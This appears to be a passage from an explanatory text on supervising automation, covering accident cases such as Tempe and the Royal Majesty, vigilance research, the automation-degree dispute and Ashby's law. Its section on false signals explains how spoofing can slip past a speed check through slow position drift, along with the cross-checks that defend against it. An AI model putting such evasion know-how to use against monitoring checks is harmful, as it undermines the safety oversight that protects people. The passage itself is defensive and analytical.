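|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 10% | 575 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 22 shifts |
| As above | 95% | 2% | 115 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 3 or 4 shifts |
| Higher | 79% | 0.2% | 12 | 1 in 3 or 4 | About 1 every shift |

The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alert. Going from the middle row to the highest threshold removes about 104 false alerts per shift and adds 0.9 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 115 times as bad as a false alert. The lowest threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 1,900 times as bad. This calculation treats every false alert as equally bad, which favors the lower thresholds, because a supervisor who gets more than one alert a minute has no time to check any of them properly.

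A better sensor improves both the hit rate and the number of false alerts. If it moved the two curves one more standard deviation apart, the designer could keep the hit rate at 95 per cent and cut false alerts from 115 per shift to 6 or 7.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

A threshold can also be a waiting time. Uber's engineers had built one into the test car that struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and investigators reconstructed how the software classified her after that.

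| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
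| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross the road away from a crossing. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. A few positions in a row are enough to show which way a person is walking, and the sensors supplied them for several seconds.

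Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 miles per hour needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in about 2.1 seconds without braking. If the software had predicted her path correctly when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped just in time.

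The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, so its engineers had programmed the software to delay braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when this delay began, but only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres away. Even then it planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had reserved hard braking for crashes that it could still prevent.

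The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It accepted that a short pause might be technically reasonable, since false alarms are normal in a system under development, but found that Uber had provided too little backup to handle a real emergency during the pause. Uber had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted warning and braking systems, partly because their radars used the same frequencies as its own. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors, but when a British test centre re-enacted the crash on a closed course, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

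The tablet in the car showed the route and the car's movement. For more than five seconds, the software detected an object ahead but could not classify it consistently, and no display showed this to the operator. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the severity of a collision.

### Two observers with one source

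A second observer seems likely to reduce the number of missed hazards. If the vehicle's software and the supervisor each miss 5 per cent of hazards, and their misses are independent, only 0.25 per cent of hazards (5 per cent of 5 per cent) go unnoticed by both.

Now suppose that the software and the supervisor depend on the same camera, and that dirt on its lens accounts for 3 percentage points of each one's 5 per cent miss rate. Both miss those 3 per cent of hazards. Each misses about 2 per cent of the rest independently, which adds only 0.04 per cent to the hazards that both miss. Out of 10,000 hazards, they would agree that the road was clear in 304 cases, about twelve times the 25 expected if all their misses were independent.

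This is why agreement is weak evidence of truth unless the inputs are independent. The second observer has reduced the misses from 5 per cent to 3, a useful improvement but far smaller than a designer would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. Designers can make the same mistake with false alarms. If an alert required two independent detectors to agree, each with the rates used earlier, the invented desk would have about 2 false alerts per shift instead of 115, but the hit rate would fall to 90 per cent. If the same reflection in a shop window can fool both detectors, most of the reduction in false alerts disappears.

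The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had an alarm that compared two positions that came from the same source. On 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to the satellite antenna's cable, which had come loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, speed and heading. The estimate ignored wind and current, which pushed the ship off course at an average of about half a mile an hour until the following evening.

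There was little sign of the change on the bridge. The receiver chirped for one second and then showed the letters SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. It had a connection for an external alarm, but nobody had attached one. The receiver also marked its positions as invalid in its messages to the autopilot. The autopilot's manufacturer had expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or nothing, and had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark.

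The autopilot had a position alarm, set to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they were practically identical. Whenever they agreed, the autopilot restarted its calculation from the receiver's position, which kept small differences from building up. On earlier voyages, bad satellite data had usually made the map jump and set off this alarm. This time the map was steady and the alarm silent, and the investigators thought the crew had probably taken this as a sign that the GPS was working.

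The officers' other checks mostly relied on the same receiver. They plotted hourly positions from it, and the map on the radar screen used it too. When the captain came to the bridge to see whether the ship was on course, he looked at the plotted positions and the map. The chief officer saw a radar echo where the map showed the first buoy of the Boston shipping lane. The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from that one, which happened to appear at the expected time and place.

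The ship did carry independent sources of information. A Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at five and six o'clock and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with a GPS error that must have exceeded ten miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the crew had not deliberately cross-checked the two systems. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting. At the usual 3 metres, it might have sounded 40 minutes before the grounding. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and later blue and white water ahead, but the officer on watch did nothing about either. A logging machine at the back of the bridge had also recorded courses alternating between 197 and 0 degrees for more than a day while the ship was steering 336.

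### False signals

Unlike a loose cable, an attacker can choose an error that will pass the checks. Satellite navigation is an easy target because the signals are very weak when they reach the ground. *Jamming* drowns them in radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. *Spoofing* replaces them with imitations, so the receiver calculates a false position. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, the director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, describes how attackers combine the two. Jamming makes the receiver lose the true signals and search blindly for anything that resembles them, and it then locks on to the stronger imitations.

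Militaries use these methods to disrupt drones and missiles, but they also affect civilian traffic. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reported for CNN that within 24 hours of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran, ships in the region appeared on their own instruments to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant or on Iranian land. Windward, a shipping intelligence firm, counted more than 1,100 affected ships on 28 February 2026, while Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 655 up to 3 March. The counts depend heavily on the method, but both firms describe large-scale interference. Ships broadcast their positions to one another and to the shore to avoid collisions, so a ship with a false position passes it on, and a traffic supervisor on land then has the same wrong picture as the crew.

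The container ship *MSC Antonia* may be an example of the damage this can do. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, its position appeared to jump hundreds of miles south in the Red Sea in May 2025, the crew became disoriented, and the ship ran aground. The salvage took more than five weeks. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that tracking firms blamed spoofing but that the shipping company had not confirmed it. Spoofing is the likely explanation, but no official investigation like the one into the *Royal Majesty* has established it.

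A jump of that size should be easy to catch, because software can ask whether the ship could have travelled so far in the time. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe false positions near Los Angeles on 29 January 2026 that implied a speed of more than 100 knots for a large container ship. No such ship can go that fast. (The minutes of the local harbour safety committee give a GPS test as the likely cause, so this was probably not an attack.)

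An attacker can defeat a speed check by shifting a vehicle's apparent position slowly. At 10 centimetres per second, vehicle 9's apparent position will be wrong by 6 metres after a minute, but the vehicle will not appear to move impossibly fast. The software can guard against this by comparing the satellite position with a source the attacker does not control, such as wheel sensors. A second satellite receiver on the same roof would not help, because it would receive the same false signals. Wheel sensors drift, however, and if their error is 1 per cent of the distance travelled, then after 800 metres the software cannot distinguish an 8-metre deception from ordinary drift.

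Fixed landmarks limit the drift. If a camera on vehicle 9 reads a street sign every 200 metres and the software uses the sign to reset the wheel-based position, the allowance for drift never has to exceed 2 metres, and a larger difference from the satellite position should trigger an alert. The reset must not come from the satellites, or the check would repeat the mistake made on the *Royal Majesty*. Uber's test car depended less on GPS, using it to find its position when the operator switched on the automated driving and then confirming its position mainly by matching lidar readings to a stored map.

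Cross-checks are less developed for other kinds of data. The National Academies warned that subtle attacks on the integrity of information can mislead both people and AI systems, and listed methods for detecting them among the gaps in research. When a cross-check finds that two sources disagree, it shows only that at least one of them is wrong. If the street sign and the satellites give different positions for vehicle 9, the cautious response is for the vehicle to stop where it is safe and send the supervisor both positions, with the source of each, rather than an average.

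## Estimating what a human monitor will notice

When a vehicle sends its supervisor two conflicting positions, the message helps only if the supervisor notices it. An engineer can treat a human monitor as a sensor with a field of view, a sampling rate and a miss rate. Estimates of these are much rougher for a person than for a lidar, because what people notice depends on what they expect and what else they are doing.

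### How often a supervisor has to look

In 1964 the psychologist John Senders published a model of how people monitor several instruments. They can look directly at only one at a time, so they sample each one with intermittent glances. Senders took the minimum sampling rate from the sampling theorem of communications engineering. The *bandwidth* of a signal is the frequency of its fastest variation. To reconstruct a signal with a bandwidth of W hertz (cycles per second), an observer needs at least 2W samples per second.

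Suppose each of the twelve invented vehicles has a display with a bandwidth of 0.05 hertz, so its quickest swing up and down takes 20 seconds. The supervisor needs to look at each display 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 times per second, or once every 10 seconds. If each look takes one second, each display takes 10 per cent of the supervisor's time, and twelve displays take 120 per cent. Even a supervisor who did nothing else would fall behind, because looking at all twelve displays takes 12 seconds.

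The load changes if some vehicles are busier than others. Suppose three are in crowded streets, with a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz, and nine are on quiet roads, with 0.02 hertz. The supervisor must look at each busy vehicle every 5 seconds, which takes 60 per cent of the supervisor's time for all three, and at each quiet one every 25 seconds, which takes 36 per cent for all nine. The total of 96 per cent is just possible, but only if the supervisor divides the looks in these proportions. A supervisor who checked all twelve in turn would look at the busy vehicles less than half as often as necessary and at the quiet ones about twice as often as necessary.

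Practised observers in Senders's experiments looked more often at the faster dials, but they looked at the slow ones more than the theorem requires and at the fast ones less. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated the experiment in 2018 with 86 people and modern eye-tracking equipment, and their results closely resembled his. They also found that whether people looked at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed, and that people did not look at regular intervals.

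The 120 per cent load is therefore a warning rather than a hard limit. In theory, an observer who picks up both a value and its rate of change at each look needs only half as many looks, which would reduce the load to 60 per cent. A supervisor who only wants to know whether a battery will last also doesn't have to reconstruct every fluctuation in its reading.

Brief events are a bigger problem, because the theorem assumes a signal with no sudden changes. If a warning appears for 3 seconds on a display that the supervisor looks at for 1 second in every 12, a look will overlap with the warning only a third of the time. A designer can fix this by keeping the warning on the screen until the supervisor acknowledges it.

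### What draws the eye

Bandwidth explains only part of where people look. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed the SEEV model, largely from studies of pilots, to include four influences:

- **Salience** is how much something stands out, for example by flashing.
- **Effort** is the cost of looking, such as turning the head or opening a menu.
- **Expectancy** is how often the person expects to find something new there, which depends largely on bandwidth.
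- **Value** is how much the information matters to the person's task.

Salience, expectancy and value attract attention, and effort discourages it. In the simplest version, the analyst scores each display on all four, adds the scores for salience, expectancy and value, and subtracts the score for effort. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 3 and all count equally. Vehicle 3's flashing request to mount the kerb scores 3 for salience, 2 for expectancy, 2 for value and 0 for effort, totalling 7. Vehicle 9's position, which looks normal on a map that the supervisor has to scroll, scores 0 for salience, 0 for expectancy, 3 for value and 1 for effort, totalling 2. The totals are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and here they predict that vehicle 3 will get much more of the supervisor's attention.

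A rare event has low expectancy almost by definition, so people tend to miss it unless it is salient or they consider it very important. Other versions of the model multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them. In these versions, if the supervisor never expects something, its value adds nothing to its total, however much harm it could do, and vehicle 9's total falls to −1.

Ideally, people would look where expectancy and value are high and ignore salience and effort. Designers can help by making important things stand out and putting them within easy view, but only for problems the software has detected. The display cannot highlight vehicle 9's slipped position if the software has not detected the error, so the supervisor has to find the most dangerous errors without the help of salience.

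### Watching for something that rarely happens

People also get worse at watching as time passes. During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes late in their watches, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a blank dial one small step per second. Observers had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half hour, at irregular intervals, for two hours. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

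Observers may detect fewer signals because they become less able to tell a signal from its background, or because signals have turned out to be rare and they start to demand stronger evidence before responding. Reminding them of the consequences of a miss can partly reverse the second effect. Later experiments found both causes, depending on the task.

Mackworth's observers had a signal every two and a half minutes on average. The supervisor at the invented desk, with one hazard per 1,000 vehicle-minutes, would have one every 83 minutes. But the supervisor also answers requests, which makes the work more varied than watching a pointer. The clock test is good evidence that attention declines within half an hour, but its percentages do not apply to other jobs.

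### When the machine is usually right

Supervisors of automation have a reason to check less often, because the machine is already monitoring for problems. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people catch the machine's failures. In a simple flight simulation, 24 students steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected abnormal readings. The system missed some abnormal readings, which the students had to spot and correct.

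The system's reliability was constant for some students, at either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent, and switched between those two values every ten minutes for the others. Students in the constant group detected about 33 per cent of the system's failures, and those in the variable group detected about 82 per cent. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, so detection was poor only when people had competing tasks and the system's reliability was constant.

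A rough calculation from these rates suggests that the more reliable system may have given the worse result when combined with its users. The variable system missed an average of 28 per cent of the abnormal readings, and its users missed 18 per cent of those, which left about 5 per cent of all abnormal readings uncorrected. The constant system with the higher reliability missed only 12.5 per cent, but if its users also detected just 33 per cent of the failures (the average for both constant groups), about 8 per cent remained uncorrected.

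This does not justify making a good system worse. Automation that misses one abnormal reading in 1,000 will outperform both of these results even if its user catches none of the misses. But a designer cannot estimate how many of the machine's misses a user will catch by multiplying its miss rate by the detection rate of an alert person with one task.

Researchers call this kind of under-monitoring *complacency*, which Dekker and Hollnagel used as their main example of a folk concept. Neville Moray, who studied supervisory control, objected more specifically that a low detection rate alone does not show complacency. By Senders's reasoning, people *should* seldom look at something that seldom goes wrong, so they will sometimes miss a failure. To show that people are complacent, a researcher has to show that they look less often than the best strategy requires. A designer has to plan for a low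 detection rate whatever its cause.

*Automation bias* is the related tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own checks. It leads to errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated flight with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. Many of those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions, even though they had accurate instruments that contradicted it.

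### Out of the loop

A supervisor who notices a failure must then understand it. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) explains why this is hard for someone who has been watching. People lose manual skills that they do not practise. They also lack a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of industrial plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but in an emergency there is no time for this. Something has usually gone wrong when the machine hands over, so the person also needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training.

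Endsley and Kiris tested the loss of awareness directly in 1995. Participants made route decisions for a car journey with an expert system (software that recommends decisions from stored rules). The five levels of control ranged from participants deciding without help to the system deciding everything. At the three levels in between, the system offered advice, acted if the participant agreed, or acted unless the participant objected. The system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

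People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had worked by hand. They also scored lower on comprehension, the second level of awareness, but no lower on perception. Intermediate levels of automation preserved more awareness than full automation did. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the change from working something out to watching a system do it.

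### Does more automation make failures worse?

Whether this result holds in general is now one of the main disputes in the field. Researchers divide a task into four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The *degree of automation* is higher if the machine takes over later stages or leaves the person less say within a stage. In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compared automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. The "lumberjack effect" is the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works but does more damage when it fails.

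The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the method in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (more automation always goes with a lower result) to +1 (more automation always goes with a higher result).

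| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is clear, but the declines in awareness and in performance after a breakdown are less certain. Both declines were significant at the usual 5 per cent level only because the analysts used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, rather than two-tailed tests.

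Failures appeared to harm performance much more in experiments that compared a machine that only analyses information with one that also chooses the action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This result has become an influential argument for leaving some decisions to people. Six experiments made this comparison, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had helped to run both. The recommendation is sensible, but the correlation needs independent confirmation.

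### The dispute over real control rooms

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four experiments used anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. They argued that these results give little support for predictions about complex workplaces. Their doubts grew out of a long series of simulator studies that, according to their 2018 paper *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, goes back to a 1997 experiment on trust.

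However, the meta-analysis treats every non-significant difference as a tie, so a very small experiment will tend to produce a correlation of zero even if there is a real effect. One of the four experiments had only six participants.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators worked in their usual crews in a full-scale power plant simulator. A computer system with four settings, from manual to highly automated, helped them carry out the plant's procedures. In the scenarios, a valve failed to close. The crews' awareness increased with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction that it would fall, and neither their workload nor their handling of the failure changed measurably.

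Wickens and his colleagues raised five objections in their reply. The first is that the fault was in a valve, which was part of the plant, while the procedure system kept working, and a working aid might well help people manage a fault. This matters a good deal for the lumberjack effect, which is about losing the aid. The experiment is still relevant to supervision because automation often works as designed while something around it fails, as happened with the autopilot of the *Royal Majesty*.

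Their second objection is to how awareness was measured. The operators rated how important various plant readings were, which they could do partly from general knowledge. Wickens and colleagues observe that knowing a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open. The operators at Three Mile Island would have done well if asked whether the valve mattered, but badly if asked whether it was open. The operators in the study also gave their ratings after each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. This objection seems decisive against the claim that awareness of the plant's current state improved, but not against the finding that the operators had a better sense of what to attend to.

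The other three objections are that the experiment had too few crews, that it had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure, and that its authors gave too little weight to the operators' opinions. With only eight crews, a simple comparison of two settings would reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Their opinions could be wrong, but they were experts who knew what the work would demand in more difficult conditions.

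Two more features of the experiment made the failure easier to handle. Every scenario contained a valve that stayed open, so the crews had reason to expect it after the first scenario. They also had no unrelated tasks, and in the 1993 gauge experiments people without other tasks missed almost nothing.

Wickens and his colleagues rightly call the question open. The laboratory evidence shows that more automation improves routine results and suggests that it makes failures harder to handle, but it does not show how much harder for trained crews. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment shows that this difficulty does not always appear, but it cannot show that it is absent from complex work in general. Designers therefore cannot reliably apply either side's numbers to a new control room.

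A stronger test would use more crews, an aid that fails without warning, and questions about the plant's state before and during the failure. Replications are uncommon in this field. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025) reports that 8.59 per cent of 550 studies in the leading journal named replication as an aim. About three quarters of the replications shared at least one author with the original study.

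Newer laboratory work examines combinations of aids. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied people doing simulated air traffic control with both advanced automation and a simpler aid that highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict. When the advanced automation failed, people were worse at detecting the failure if the highlighting had failed too, apparently because they relied on it to direct their attention. A simple backup can therefore help people catch the failures of a more complex system, provided the two do not fail together.

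Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether degrees of automation are a useful concept for designers. They cite several airlines that gave pilots a fixed ladder of levels and later dropped it, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, in many combinations that have no natural order from less to more automation. At a workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This criticism would stand even if the lumberjack effect were real.

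### Drivers who supervise their cars

Driving now provides the largest body of evidence on ordinary people as supervisors. In partially automated driving, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. It expressed differences from manual driving on a standard scale, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

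They found no overall difference in mental workload (0.04). Drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on, a medium effect (0.51) that held for both glances at the instrument panel and glances elsewhere. Drivers also spent slightly more time on other activities, such as using a phone (0.28), but that increase was large in simulators (0.76, from only three samples) and too small to distinguish from zero on real roads (0.11, from seven).

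The result on where drivers looked is the most reliable of the three. Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies without a significant result to stay unpublished, in the data on workload and on other activities, but not in the data on looking. The size of the effect still varied a lot between studies, for reasons that are only partly clear, though drivers' experience may be one. In two of the on-road studies, the drivers who turned to other activities more when the automation was on were those who already knew such systems, so tests with beginners may make supervision look safer than it is.

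An earlier review seems to contradict the finding on workload. de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, found that drivers rated their workload at 43.5 per cent of the scale when driving manually and 22.7 per cent in highly automated cars. But drivers of highly automated cars, unlike those of partially automated ones, do not have to watch the road all the time. Together, the two reviews suggest that automation greatly reduces workload only if it also frees the driver from constant watching. This fits the older finding that keeping watch is tiring, even though it looks like doing nothing.

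The earlier review also found that automation could raise or lower awareness. Drivers noticed more with automation than without it if they had instructions or a reason to look for objects around them, because they had attention to spare, but they noticed less if they were busy with something else. How people use the attention that automation frees therefore matters at least as much as the amount freed.

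Vasta and Biondi did not measure missed hazards, and drivers can look away without missing one. US guidelines for in-car devices treat single glances of more than two seconds as distracting. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 56 metres in two seconds.

### Designing for a monitor who misses things

Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sorted the remedies that researchers propose into six groups. Designers can avoid giving people the job of monitoring, shorten it, or change how it feels, for example by having the driver share the steering. They can also train and select people for it, support their understanding of the system, or make better use of cues in the surroundings. Around 70 per cent or more of the influential studies they surveyed recommended something from each of the last two groups. Fewer than about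 5 per cent recommended avoiding the job, although that is the only remedy that does not depend on people staying attentive.

Where a monitoring job is necessary, an organization can measure how well its own supervisors do it. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and recording how many the screeners find. The invented desk could do the same with simulated faults. If a supervisor noticed 42 out of 60, the estimated detection rate would be 70 per cent, with a margin of error from about 57 to 80 per cent. The tests would also make faults more common, so supervisors would expect them more, and low expectancy is the weak point according to the SEEV model. The 70 per cent would therefore hold only while the tests continued. It would also apply only to faults similar to the simulated ones.

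## Working out how much one supervisor can oversee

A supervisor who notices every problem still needs a suitable response to each one, and enough time to make it. Ashby's law compares the number of different problems with the number of different responses. A measure called fan-out compares how long a machine can run alone with how long the supervisor takes to help it.

### Disturbances, responses and outcomes

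In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published the law of requisite variety, which he described as a game. One player picks a disturbance, represented by a row of a table. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a response, represented by a column. The cell where the row and column meet contains the outcome.

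Suppose a vehicle overseen from the invented desk can run late by any whole number of minutes from 0 to 15, which makes 16 possible disturbances. The supervisor has four responses: leave the vehicle's round unchanged, or save 4, 8 or 12 minutes by giving some of its stops to another vehicle. The table groups the delays in fours to save space.

| Minutes lost | Leave alone | Save 4 | Save 8 | Save 12 |
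|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | **0 to 3 late** | 1 to 4 early | 5 to 8 early | 9 to 12 early |
| 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 late | **0 to 3 late** | 1 to 4 early | 5 to 8 early |
| 8 to 11 | 8 to 11 late | 4 to 7 late | **0 to 3 late** | 1 to 4 early |
| 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 late | 8 to 11 late | 4 to 7 late | **0 to 3 late** |

If the supervisor always picks the response in bold, the vehicle finishes on time or 1, 2 or 3 minutes late. These four outcomes are the fewest possible with four responses. Each response turns only one of the 16 delays into any particular outcome, so four responses can turn at most four delays into that outcome. The 16 delays therefore lead to at least 16/4 = 4 outcomes.

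Engineers usually count variety in bits, the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possibilities, so that they can subtract instead of dividing:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Here the disturbances have 4 bits (2⁴ = 16) and the responses have 2 bits (2² = 4). At least 2 bits remain, which again means four outcomes.

Now suppose the display shows only "on schedule" for delays under 8 minutes and "delayed" for 8 minutes or more. The supervisor still has four buttons but can use only two of them, because a delay of 1 minute looks the same as a delay of 6. The best policy is to leave the round alone when it is "on schedule" and save 8 minutes when it is "delayed", which still leaves 16/2 = 8 possible outcomes, from on time to 7 minutes late. Adding a fifth button would not reduce that number, but a display with four bands of delay would bring it back down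 to four.

The law depends on awareness because the number of situations a supervisor can tell apart may set the limit. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states this limit in general form for software agents built on language models. It is the number of responses an agent can produce or the number of situations it can tell apart, whichever is smaller. The same calculation applies to a human supervisor.

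### What the law assumes

The law assumes that the regulator knows the disturbance before responding, and that the same response to two different disturbances never produces the same outcome. The second assumption often fails in practice. If the invented company promises customers only a two-minute window, a vehicle that is 2 minutes late and one that is 3 minutes late count as the same outcome. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts an extra term for this effect, which it calls buffering. Merging the outcomes in pairs subtracts 1 bit, so four responses could leave as few as two outcomes.

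The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not how good they are. Suppose the supervisor's four responses saved 0, 1, 2 or 3 minutes instead of 0, 4, 8 or 12. The supervisor could still reduce the 16 delays to four outcomes, but these would be on time or 4, 8 or 12 minutes late. A designer therefore has to decide which outcomes are acceptable before applying the law. If being up to 3 minutes late is acceptable, the original four responses are enough.

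Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called requisite variety "a limited tautology" rather than a general law, and warned that treating it as an empirical truth could make designers miss options. Ashby had already conceded much of this, writing that the law does not depend on experiment and comparing it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* describes it as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. The law is still useful, as the two-band display shows, even if it is true by counting alone. But Dewhurst's warning is fair, since a designer who thinks only about adding responses could overlook the easier option of loosening the timetable.

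The law gives numbers only if someone can list the disturbances, responses and outcomes. That is possible for delays measured in whole minutes, but much harder for blocked streets. A fallen branch could count as one disturbance or fifty, depending on whether its size, the width of the pavement and the people walking past call for different responses.

One of Ashby's exercises concerns a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, or about 6.3 bits per second. Since ships can normally steer safely with these controls, he asked readers to infer an upper limit on the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten them. The inference assumes that the controls are sufficient, which is what a designer would want to find out. Elsewhere he applied the law to dictators and concluded that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to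 one man's power. Here the law is only an analogy, because nobody has counted the disturbances in a country.

For most supervisory jobs, the law of requisite variety is best used as a set of questions: which situations need different responses, whether the supervisor can tell those situations apart, and whether there is a response for each. Humr and colleagues argue that autonomous systems lack requisite variety. A system can only lack it relative to a particular set of disturbances, so their claim can't be checked without a list of those disturbances.

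### Whether a regulator must be a model

A regulator must choose the right responses as well as have enough of them. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published an article titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* connects the article with later work in information theory and nonlinear dynamics. Control room designers like to quote Conant and Ashby's title because it seems to prove that a supervisor needs a good mental model of the machine.

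The proof shows something narrower. In it, a good regulator is one that makes the outcomes as predictable as possible (technically, one that minimises their entropy). Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses when the system is in the same state. If those responses lead to different outcomes, sticking to one of them could make the outcomes more predictable. If they lead to the same outcome, sticking to one makes the outcomes no less predictable. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always gives the same response in the same state. In the theorem, "model" means only this rule, which assigns a response to each state.

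Such a rule need not contain any knowledge of how the system works, and it can assign the same response to every state. If the invented supervisor answered every request with an order to stop, the outcome would always be a stationary vehicle. Because that outcome is perfectly predictable, the supervisor would count as a good regulator while knowing nothing about vehicles. A supervisor who reliably crashed every vehicle in the same way would also count, since the definition is based on how predictable the outcomes are, regardless of whether anyone wants them. The theorem also allows the regulator to respond to the system's actual state, but finding out that state is most of a supervisor's work.

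Supervisors need to understand their machines. The evidence for this comes from experiments such as Endsley and Kiris's, and the theorem adds little to it.

### Responses that nobody can use

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It lists four conditions for control: the ability to set goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; sufficiently aligned goals between the parts of the system; and requisite variety. In the paper, variety includes how much force a system can apply, how often it can intervene, and whether its decision-making will use the power it has. *Intrinsic variety* is the range of responses a system could make, and *effective variety* is the range it actually uses.

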